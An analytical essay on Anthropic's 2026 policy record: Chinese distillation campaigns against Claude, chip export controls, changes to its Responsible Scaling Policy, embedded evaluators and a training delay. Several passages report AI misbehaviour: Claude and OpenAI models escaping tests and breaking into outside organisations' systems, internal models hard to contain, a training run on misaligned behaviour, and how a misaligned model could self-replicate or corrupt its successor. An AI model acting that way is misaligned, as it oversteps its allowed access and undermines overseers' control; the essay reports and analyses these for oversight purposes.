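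Chinese customers of the relay services pay as much as 70% to 90% less than Anthropic's official prices. The services can afford this partly because they use free credits from new accounts, and partly because they save customers' conversations and sell them to AI companies. A distiller can therefore buy Claude's answers without having an account.

The sales ban may have helped this trade, because professors, students and programmers in China can't buy Claude directly and have to go through a middleman, who can record everything. But lifting the ban would hardly solve the problem, since it would give the AI companies direct access too. Uren doubts that the US government can do much about the market without stopping everyone from using the models.

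### The accusations of 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is presumably one prompt and its answer. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

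Anthropic said it had identified all three "with high confidence" from internet addresses, the technical data attached to requests, and the servers involved. In some cases, other companies had also seen the same actors on their own systems. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic found it. After Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

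Anthropic next accused Alibaba. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* reports that Anthropic sent a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren on 10 June, before a hearing on AI. In it, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between 22 April and 5 June to operators linked to Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, who used almost 25,000 accounts. Anthropic wanted the government to "penalize bad behavior" and noted that Alibaba's New York listing made it accountable to American regulators.

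On 10 September Anthropic published a 154-page report on misuse of Claude in general, with a section on distillation by seven Chinese companies:

| Company | Exchanges counted | What Anthropic says it did |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million, May to July | Collected Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models, and used Claude in its own AI research |
| Moonshot | 23 million, May to July | Answered some of its users with Claude, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training |
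| DeepSeek | 12.1 million, 14 days in July | Answered selected users with Claude, and collected its reasoning |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July | Collected Claude's reasoning, and used Claude to clean up training data |
| Xiaomi | 400,000, 20 days in March and April | Replayed its own users' conversations through Claude |
| SenseTime | No figure | Bought other people's conversations with Claude |
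| MiniMax | No figure | Ran a relay service through a shell company, apparently to harvest conversations |

Anthropic accuses only Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly giving their users Claude's answers. It says Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day period, mostly to Anthropic's Opus models, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Xiaomi's users got answers from Xiaomi's model, and the company sent their conversations to Claude afterwards.

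Some of the forwarded material was very sensitive. One Kimi user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, uploaded surveillance data about one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. A DeepSeek user exposed working credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic had justified its sales rule partly by the fear that Chinese companies would have to share data with the Chinese government, but in these cases Chinese companies had apparently sent Chinese and Russian state secrets to Anthropic.

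The figures for Alibaba also raise a question about Anthropic's defences, because either Alibaba more than tripled its daily rate of copying after the period covered by the June letter, or Anthropic had missed a lot of the copying the first time. The figures in the letter work out to about 640,000 exchanges a day. Even if all of those exchanges are included in the September report's total of 151 million, at least 122 million remain for the eight weeks from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day.

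The defences sometimes worked, but a distiller they stopped could switch to a less protected model. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills but gave up because Fable's safeguards spoiled the results. Anthropic says Zhipu's staff then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they judged the safeguards on those models to be weaker.

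### The denials, and what outsiders could check

Just before Amodei's September essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI. Distillation is common, as the ministry said, but companies don't need thousands of fake accounts to distil their own models.

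Another part of the Chinese government seems to have taken Anthropic's report more seriously. According to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*, which cites people with knowledge of the matter, China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot sent sensitive user data to Claude. The inquiry concerns the harm to Chinese users. It doesn't prove that the leaks happened, but if the regulator confirmed them, that would support one of Anthropic's most surprising accusations.

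Outsiders can't check most of the rest, because Anthropic holds the records of who sent what to Claude and has published only descriptions of them. They can't confirm the totals, or that a group of accounts belonged to Alibaba and not to a reseller with Alibaba among its customers. Such a mix-up is a real possibility, because Anthropic says some accounts in Alibaba's pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. News outlets, including CNA in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), sensibly presented the claims as accusations.

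OpenAI and Google have both reported similar campaigns against their own models, and the three American agencies endorsed the general charge, though they may have relied partly on what the companies told them. Chinese laboratories are therefore very probably copying American models on a large scale. The exact numbers are less certain, as is the claim that copying explains much of China's progress.

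It is also harder for Anthropic to get sympathy for having its work copied because in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit from authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That lawsuit has no bearing on whether Alibaba used fake accounts.

### Amodei's case for chip controls

Amodei was already arguing for stricter controls on chip exports when DeepSeek startled American investors in January 2025. He argued in an essay that month that DeepSeek's success didn't weaken the case for them. Later that year he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, that China now had one company able to build models near the frontier, and that its ability to keep doing so would depend on how many chips it could get.

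In January 2026, the Trump administration was preparing to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In an interview with Bloomberg at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Amodei called this a big mistake. He said America was many years ahead of China in making chips, and that the heads of Chinese AI companies blamed the embargo for holding them back. He compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. The comparison is overdone, since a nuclear weapon has no civilian use and most AI chips are used for ordinary commercial work, but in both cases the buyer keeps the product even if the seller later regrets the sale.

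The May policy paper gives the fullest version of the argument, which rests on three premises:

1. How capable a country's AI models are depends heavily on how much computing power it has.
2. China can't make enough advanced chips itself, so America and its allies can limit its computing power.
3. A large lead would let democracies shape the rules for AI and negotiate with China over safety from a position of strength.

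The paper concludes that America should keep the controls, enforce them better and close the loopholes. According to the paper, America may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it also stops distillation.

#### Whether capability depends on computing power

Researchers widely accept that more computing power makes better models, all else being equal. But better methods steadily reduce the computing power needed for any given result. In his January 2025 essay, Amodei guessed that the amount needed was falling by a factor of about four each year.

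His guess makes a rough test possible. If Chinese companies had a tenth of the computing power of American ones and used equally good methods, they would reach each level of capability once the computing power it required had fallen tenfold. At a fourfold reduction every year, that takes log(10)/log(4) years, so they should be around 20 months behind.

The actual gap looks much smaller. Anthropic's May paper puts American models "at least several months" ahead, and the company says Zhipu's GLM-5.3 nearly caught up with Mythos at hacking in about eight months. For computing power alone to explain an eight-month gap, the amount needed to match a given model would have to fall about 32-fold a year.

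Anthropic explains the difference by talent, smuggled or rented chips, and distillation. This may well be right, but it makes the argument hard to refute, because Anthropic can take Chinese companies falling behind as evidence that the controls work and their keeping up as evidence that they are getting around them. Chinese companies may also devote a larger share of their chips to training, since American companies need so many to serve customers. In that case, the gap in computing power available to train a new model is smaller than the gap in total computing power suggests.

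GLM-5.3 doesn't fit the explanation perfectly. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos, which isn't available to the general public, and that Zhipu gave up on Fable. So Zhipu apparently came close to Mythos at this skill without learning from it. It may have learned a lot from the other American company's model, but some of the progress was probably its own. DeepSeek's earlier work suggests the same. In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong discussion of the 2025 essay, one reader wondered whether Amodei was deliberately playing down R1-Zero, a model DeepSeek had trained to reason by trial and error without first showing it worked examples.

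Computing power is still a large advantage. Companies need it to test new methods as well as to train models, and that need grows as AI does more of the research. The evidence supports a weaker version of the premise, in which a shortage of chips sets Chinese companies back by months rather than years.

#### Whether China can make enough chips

The evidence for this premise is better. The May paper cites an analysis of the product plans of Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. The analysis projects that the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have 4% of the total processing power of those Nvidia makes, falling to 2% in 2027. Google and Amazon also make large numbers of AI chips, so comparing Huawei with Nvidia alone understates American production.

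Huawei's output could be growing even as its share falls. If Nvidia's output tripled between the two years, Huawei could increase its own by half and still drop from 4% to 2%. Huawei's chips may also be enough for many everyday uses of AI long before they are enough to train the best models.

China's difficulty is in manufacturing chips. The most advanced ones require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and Chinese companies can't buy those machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which China can't yet make in large quantities. In his Senate testimony, Chhabra called access to chips and chipmaking tools the "most significant, controllable factor" in whether China could close the gap.

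But a country that can't make enough chips may still get them elsewhere. The May paper itself gives examples. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted American chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, which is apparently legal because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. The paper cites another estimate that, with stricter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. That is much less than the 25 to 1 lead that the comparison between Nvidia and Huawei suggests.

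Some critics say the controls encourage China to develop its own chips. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, used a version of this argument in 2025 to persuade President Trump to drop a ban. Huang argued that it was better for China to depend on American designs than to go without them. Former officials from Trump's first term were among those who called Trump's decision "a strategic misstep".

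Anthropic answers that China's big semiconductor programmes began years before the controls, and that its chipmakers remain far behind despite enormous subsidies. This shows that Beijing wanted independence anyway, but the controls could still have made a difference, because a Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and those orders pay for Huawei's next chip. The disagreement is largely about how fast AI will develop. If the next two or three years are decisive, as Amodei believes, the controls are worth having even if they lead to stronger Chinese chipmakers in the 2030s. If AI develops more slowly, the controls could delay China briefly and leave it with a lasting chip industry of its own.

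#### Whether a lead helps democracies bargain

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei wrote that China leading in AI would be a grave danger to America and everyone else. He called for continued restrictions on the best chips and the machines that make them, but also said that slowing AI down globally "will require cooperation with China".

Beijing rejected this combination. The state-run *Global Times* said the following day that the essay was full of measures to contain China and amounted to a "Cold War playbook" for AI. On Monday 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI, and that all parties should work together. Trump and Xi Jinping planned to discuss AI at a meeting ten days later. Trump played down the calls for a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

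The charge of fearmongering is easy for Beijing to make, since China has an obvious interest in getting more chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked the harder question of what cooperation on frontier safety would even look like if America also restricts China's access to the computing power that frontier AI needs.

Amodei answers that an equal race is the most dangerous situation. If Chinese and American companies are level, each will be afraid to spend extra months on safety, and each government will be afraid to regulate. A country with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind. It also has something to offer in negotiations, which is why Anthropic said in its May paper that the prospects for talks are best when America has a large advantage.

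The Cold War provides evidence on both sides. Washington and Moscow agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, when America had far more nuclear weapons. But the first treaty limiting their long-range missile launchers came in 1972, after the Soviet Union had largely caught up. The West restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War, so export controls don't make agreements impossible. Still, a lagging country may refuse a deal that would keep it behind.

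A more fundamental objection is that the policy creates the hostility it is meant to guard against. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that Amodei ignores the "security dilemma", in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another, which arms itself in response. Bauschard adds that if AI becomes as powerful as Amodei expects, we have no reason to assume America would still control it. Without that control, a national lead would be of little use to anyone. Both objections are stronger against the long American lead that Anthropic wants than against keeping some lead while talks go on, because giving up that lead wouldn't remove China's reasons to compete.

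Amodei's plan, which is meant to gain an extra year or two for safety work, depends heavily on the size of the lead. If Chinese companies are eight months behind and keep up their pace, American companies can slow down by only about eight months in total before the Chinese companies catch up. He therefore needs either a larger lead or China's agreement, and pursuing a larger lead may make agreement harder to get.

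Distillation changes this calculation in Amodei's favour. A Chinese model trained mainly on American models' answers will improve more slowly if the American models do. The more Chinese progress depends on copying, as Anthropic says it does, the safer it is for American companies to slow down even without an agreement, and the weaker "China won't stop" becomes as an excuse for racing.

### Who pays for the controls

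American AI companies have a commercial reason to support chip controls. The controls weaken Chinese competitors and remove Chinese buyers from the market for scarce chips, so Anthropic can probably buy more chips at a lower price. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion when Amodei proposed his plan.

However, the same reasoning should apply to OpenAI, which according to Mowshowitz has stopped supporting the controls. Either OpenAI thinks the controls do little for it, or it thinks openly supporting them would hurt it more than the controls help. In both cases, profit alone is a poor explanation of why Anthropic still supports them. Anthropic could also be sincere about a policy that happens to benefit it.

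Amodei says distillation is not a major commercial threat to Anthropic, which would mean the company isn't fighting it mainly to protect its sales. The figures so far support him. Most of the copying Anthropic has reported took place between May and July, yet its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter. The direct losses from fraudulent accounts are probably small too. If the 151 million answers in the Alibaba campaign averaged 1,000 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word), at $25 per million tokens, they would have cost less than $4 million. Long programming sessions could easily cost ten times as much, but even that would be less than half a percent of one quarter's revenue.

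The greater danger for Anthropic is that models trained on Claude's answers become good, cheap competitors. ABC News says Chinese models are often cheaper than advanced American ones and, by some measures, just as capable. The May paper says businesses have been slower to adopt openly available Chinese models than closed ones, which is reassuring for Anthropic but may not last. The company has used more alarming language in Washington. Its June letter said that distillation turns "hundreds of billions of dollars in American investment and R&D" into a subsidy for geopolitical competitors. Amodei can reconcile this with his claim by saying the harm is to national security, but a subsidy to a company's competitors is normally a commercial threat too.

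He also says that supporting controls has strained Anthropic's relations with its suppliers. This is plausible mainly for Nvidia, which loses sales in China because of the controls. Google and Amazon, which supply Anthropic with chips they design themselves, have much less to lose there. In 2025 Nvidia publicly accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales" about chip smuggling, a complaint that has looked worse since the Supermicro charges.

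Lasting harm to Anthropic is harder to find. In November 2025, after that quarrel, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Two months later Amodei criticised Nvidia's sales to China at Davos, yet in November 2026 several of Anthropic's suppliers of chips and computing power still bought shares in it. Anthropic might have had better prices or earlier deliveries without the dispute, but there is no public evidence of this. Amodei took a real risk at Davos by criticising the business of a company that had just promised Anthropic billions and whose chips it needed. But Nvidia had a good reason not to retaliate, because Anthropic was one of the world's largest buyers of computing power.

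## What Anthropic's safety policy binds it to do

Calvin's fifth and sixth criticisms are that the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and the frontier compliance framework oblige Anthropic to do little. Whether he is right depends on their exact wording, because a safety policy mixes several kinds of statement that can sound alike.

A commitment is a promise, which a company breaks if it doesn't do what it said. A plan is something the company intends to do but may revise. A forecast is what it expects to happen, and a report is an account of what it has already found or done.

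Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, contains commitments, plans and forecasts. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models, every three to six months. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap is a plan whose goals, Anthropic says, "are not hard commitments". Anthropic forecasts that it will keep its models from significantly helping small groups make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but says it can't guarantee this.

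Even a real commitment may not constrain a company much. A factory owner, for example, might promise to shut a plant whenever its emissions pass a limit. That promise does little to constrain the owner if the owner measures the emissions, can raise the limit overnight and faces no penalty for breaking the promise.

### The promise before 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite that Calvin objects to, named certain dangerous abilities and the safeguards each would require. One was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. A model with this ability needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections against misuse and against theft by non-state attackers. If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below the threshold, it would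 act as though the model had crossed it.

When the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it had no such measures, it promised to withdraw the model, or to delete the model's weights if the problem was security. Anthropic also promised that if a new model still in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, "we will pause training" until that security was in place.

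Under this promise, Anthropic could resume training once the weights were secure, even if its filters against misuse weren't ready. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, also a member of staff, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower the required safeguards if another developer reached a threshold without adequate protection, but it would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

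In May 2025 the promise led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. But version 2.2 of the policy had made one change, which made ASL-3 easier to meet. Anthropic no longer had to guard against theft by "sophisticated insiders", such as employees with standing access to the systems that process a model's weights. It argued that people were more likely to misuse the model by getting round its filters than by stealing it. That argument has some merit, but the change took effect only eight days before the release.

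Something similar had happened on a smaller scale the year before. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists the ways it fell short of the first RSP. For example, it completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. The three-day delay endangered nobody, and Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing it. Still, the company itself found the lapses, judged that they posed minimal risk, and then relaxed the rule by extending the interval between tests from three months to six.

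### What replaced it

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026 and has amended it four times since. The table compares the last version before the rewrite with the one from July:

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must pause training | When a new model is as capable as one that needs stronger security, and that security isn't in place | In two situations that depend on its competitors |
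| When it must hold back a model | When it has neither the required safeguards nor equivalent temporary ones | In the same two situations |
| What it must publish | Summaries of its tests and safeguards when it releases a model | A Risk Report every three to six months, covering some models that only its staff use |
| What outsiders must review | Whether it followed its own procedures, about once a year | The same, and in limited cases the Risk Report itself |
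| Who judges the risk | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two, plus the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust if the argument leans heavily on the risk from competitors |
| Who may change the policy | The board, on a proposal from the same two people and after consulting the Trust | The same |

Calvin's fifth criticism is therefore right on its main point. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit" to unilaterally following its recommendations for the industry. It still says it will keep its biological safeguards at least as strong as they are now, whatever competitors do, but it no longer promises to stop whenever its safeguards fall short.

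The two situations in which Anthropic promises to delay development and release are these:

- It has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and clear evidence that no competitor is close to one. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

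Anthropic has not promised to delay if it is level with a careless competitor. This is probably the most dangerous situation, and also a likely one. CA23 estimated that Anthropic's lead would be less than a month, which would rarely count as significant. The second promise can lapse because of a single company anywhere in the world. Suppose Anthropic has three close competitors and, for each one, an 80% chance of getting strong evidence that it is careful. If those chances are independent, Anthropic has only about a 51% chance of getting that evidence for all three (0.8³). With five competitors, the chance falls to about 33%.

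Anthropic has moved its exception for careless competitors from a footnote in version 2.2 into the main text, and it has also changed the default. It previously had to pause unless it went through the process of changing the rules, but now it may continue unless it has good evidence about its competitors. It admits that it often won't have enough information to tell. One participant in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on LessWrong, called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "of course massive". That seems right to me, even though the old policy was never quite unconditional.

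### When a model counts as "highly capable"

Both promises to delay also depend on a definition of "highly capable" that Anthropic finds difficult. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. Anthropic would also count the threshold as crossed if AI had made two years' progress in one, automated research was plausibly a substantial cause, and progress seemed likely to speed up further. If models normally improved by a factor of nine a year, two years' progress would mean improving by a factor of 81.

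METR's November finding of a doubled pace sounds very close to Anthropic's threshold, but it covered only well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns capabilities as a whole. However, Anthropic compares the current pace with progress before AI contributed much to research, and AI was already contributing something in late 2025. Someone could reasonably argue that by the autumn the company was near the threshold or had already crossed it.

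Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and it has reworded the definition twice since February. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It explained that the threshold should mark the start of runaway self-improvement. That reasoning is coherent, but the change also makes the threshold harder to reach.

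### Flexibility and the problem of stopping alone

Amodei defended the new RSP to Calvin by saying that the company needs flexibility. The policy's history supports this argument when it comes to methods. Nobody in 2023 could have known which tests would be informative in 2026, and Anthropic now considers a fixed list of controls for future models too rigid. It would rather require a strong argument for safety without specifying what the argument should contain.

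But Anthropic could have kept its promise to wait until it had shown that a model was safe, while staying flexible about how to show it. The need for better tests doesn't explain why it dropped that promise.

Anthropic's separate argument for making its promise conditional rests on what it calls a collective action problem. If a careful company stops and the others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the best models. Keeping the promise would then be a large sacrifice that may leave the world less safe. A conditional promise might even have a better effect on competitors, because a competitor that wants Anthropic to slow down has a reason to show that it is being careful itself. If Anthropic stopped regardless, that competitor would gain from the pause without doing anything.

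Critics can answer that if Anthropic drops its promise whenever it expects serious inconvenience from keeping it, the promise never constrained the company. Anthropic conceded in the new policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Two weeks before rewriting the policy, the company had said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher, the old policy's first threshold for AI research.

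Meeting that threshold alone would have required little extra work from Anthropic. It called for ASL-3 security, which the company already had, and a written case about the danger of misaligned models, which it was already preparing. The next threshold, for a model that dramatically accelerated AI development, would have been harder to meet because it required at least security against theft by states, which could take years to build. So Anthropic dropped the promise before it had to choose between keeping it and staying at the frontier, though it would probably have faced that choice later.

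The events of 2026 count partly against both arguments. The most expensive delay on Amodei's list, holding back the Mythos-class models, had little to do with the RSP. Version 2.2 only called for further assessment of hacking skills, and version 3.4 has no threshold for them. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also paused some of its training environments to improve monitoring after Claude models broke into outsiders' systems that summer. Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. To its credit, Anthropic evidently will slow down without a promise. But these pauses suggest that a company can pause alone for a few months and stay at the frontier, so the argument about handing over the lead applies mainly to long or open-ended pauses. Anthropic could have kept an unconditional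 promise to make short ones.

### The frontier compliance framework

The RSP is voluntary, but the frontier compliance framework exists because California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and fines them if they don't comply with it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported on 19 December that Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans, less than two weeks before the law took effect. This partly explains why Calvin calls Anthropic the first company to add a weaker second document.

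Anthropic says the framework describes how it assesses and reduces the risks of hacking, of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and of AI sabotage and loss of control. The RSP's list of thresholds does not include hacking.

Anthropic says in the RSP that it wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures, and that it will use separate documents to meet legal duties that go further or differ. For example, the RSP uses "catastrophic risk" in the ordinary sense, while SB 53 defines the term with specific thresholds. This is a good reason to write two documents, but it means California can fine Anthropic for breaking the framework and not for breaking the more ambitious promises in the RSP. If Anthropic published no Risk Report for a year, it would mainly suffer embarrassment, though investors in a listed company might also have grounds to complain if it had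 misled them.

Amodei's defence of flexibility is weaker here, because a legal duty is supposed to be hard to escape. A better defence would be that fines make companies cautious about what they promise. If every sentence of the RSP were enforceable, Anthropic's lawyers would probably remove many of them, and the public would learn less about its plans. Anthropic may therefore promise more in total by having two documents, but a regulator will be able to enforce only the weaker promises.

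#### Models that only the company uses

Calvin complains more specifically that nothing in the framework binds Anthropic's internal deployment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this matters. A misaligned model could start running copies of itself inside the company without permission, or corrupt the training of its successor, long before anyone outside had access to it, so tests just before release would come too late. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it tests AI models and wants to work inside AI companies as an evaluator, but the reasoning is sound.

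Anthropic's duties concerning internal models are mostly to report on them. SB 53 requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, according to Anthropic's statement endorsing the law. The RSP requires Risk Reports to include internal models whose risks significantly exceed those already covered, which means at least any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes between reports that it has such a model, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

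Under these duties, the public would learn about a dangerous internal model fairly soon, provided that Anthropic recognised the danger, but the duties would not stop the company from using the model. Calvin's objection therefore applies to much of the RSP as well as to the framework, except in the two situations where Anthropic has promised to delay.

### What the Risk Reports and their reviewers have achieved

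The disclosure requirements are the strongest part of the new RSP. If Anthropic believes its models pose significant risks, it must say so, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. At least 200 employees must see each report unredacted, and Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches of the policy.

The August 2026 report suggests that this produces more than publicity. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* takes several topics from it, including a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour and a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Few companies would disclose either fact unless they had to. The second also shows that Anthropic was still far from achieving its plan to keep "eyes on everything" in its internal AI development.

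The policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and omits so much that readers can't judge its conclusions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. Anthropic has gone beyond this requirement. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared four months before Anthropic rewrote the policy, and METR has reviewed several reports since.

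One of these reviews, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, was quite critical. It concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development. In late October, Mowshowitz summed up a METR review as questioning Anthropic's methodology but affirming that the risk was low.

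METR thinks Anthropic's conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 is sound but finds mistakes in the argument for it. Those mistakes could become dangerous if Anthropic used the same reasoning for a much more capable model. Because its models are improving quickly, a sound conclusion about Opus 4.6 is limited reassurance if the argument for it was weak.

The review also shows that when an outsider disagrees, the disagreement becomes public. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision. Anthropic hopes that reviewers' judgements will influence its staff and the public, but it has not promised to delay anything until a reviewer is satisfied.

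### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can now see much more than a finished report. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, put the team at six people and reported that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the company can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, since Anthropic could remove a secret from a report without changing its conclusions. How well the arrangement works will depend on what Anthropic treats as sensitive.

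SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic wants its evaluators to be independent, so they cannot own its shares. METR, a nonprofit, is better placed to be independent than Accenture, which helps businesses adopt AI. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

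Using such evaluators is better than having a company check itself, but they can only hold Anthropic to what it has promised. They can confirm that it published a Risk Report on time. If Anthropic trains a model that worries them while a careless competitor is close behind, they can voice their concerns publicly, but they could not accuse Anthropic of breaking a promise to stop.

### The doubts of staff and the delayed training run

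On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. According to Axios, these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

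Axios didn't establish how many employees it meant by "many", and worried staff are more likely to talk to a reporter. But Anthropic did not dismiss the story, and responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. The first point is very close to Calvin's about internal deployment. If Anthropic has concluded that one of these models poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, the 30 days it has to publish an analysis have begun.

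Six days later, in his second essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei announced a training delay. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reported for the Associated Press that Anthropic would put off training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, wrote that the delay affected pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and would last until at least January. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by then.

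Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, wrote for CNN that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, which is a different step from delaying pre-training. A delay to pre-training postpones the next model itself, including for Anthropic's own staff, so it addresses Calvin's concern about internal use much better than the Mythos delay did.

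The delay is still modest. Smaller research and development work continues, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January* (2026), which summarises other outlets' reports. AiSeek also reports that more than 100 technical staff have moved to safety and security work, and that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model before using it to develop the next generation. This wait is short, but it directly limits internal deployment.

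The announcement fits poorly with the reasoning behind the new RSP, because Anthropic argued in February that a company that pauses alone may make the world less safe, and then paused alone in November. It could reply that six weeks is too short to lose the lead, which is probably true, but then it could also promise pauses of that length in advance. Amodei also called for a law that would block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, which is roughly what Anthropic used to promise for its own models. If the law applied to every American developer, it would largely solve the problem of pausing alone, but it would not bind developers in China.

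Amodei went further in the essay, writing that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Anthropic itself would judge whether that condition had been met. He described the steps taken in November as voluntary and said he hoped to formalise them over time. Until Anthropic does so, it can shorten or abandon the 14-day wait without amending the RSP.

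## The break-ins by Claude models: faulty setup or misaligned behaviour

Anthropic's safety policy relies on the company to recognise when one of its models is dangerous. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to make a similar judgement about Claude models that had broken into the computers of real organisations. Calvin's seventh criticism is that Anthropic gave Congress the wrong explanation for the break-ins.

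### What happened

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and broken into systems at Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three break-ins. In August the company found a fourth, which its first search had missed.

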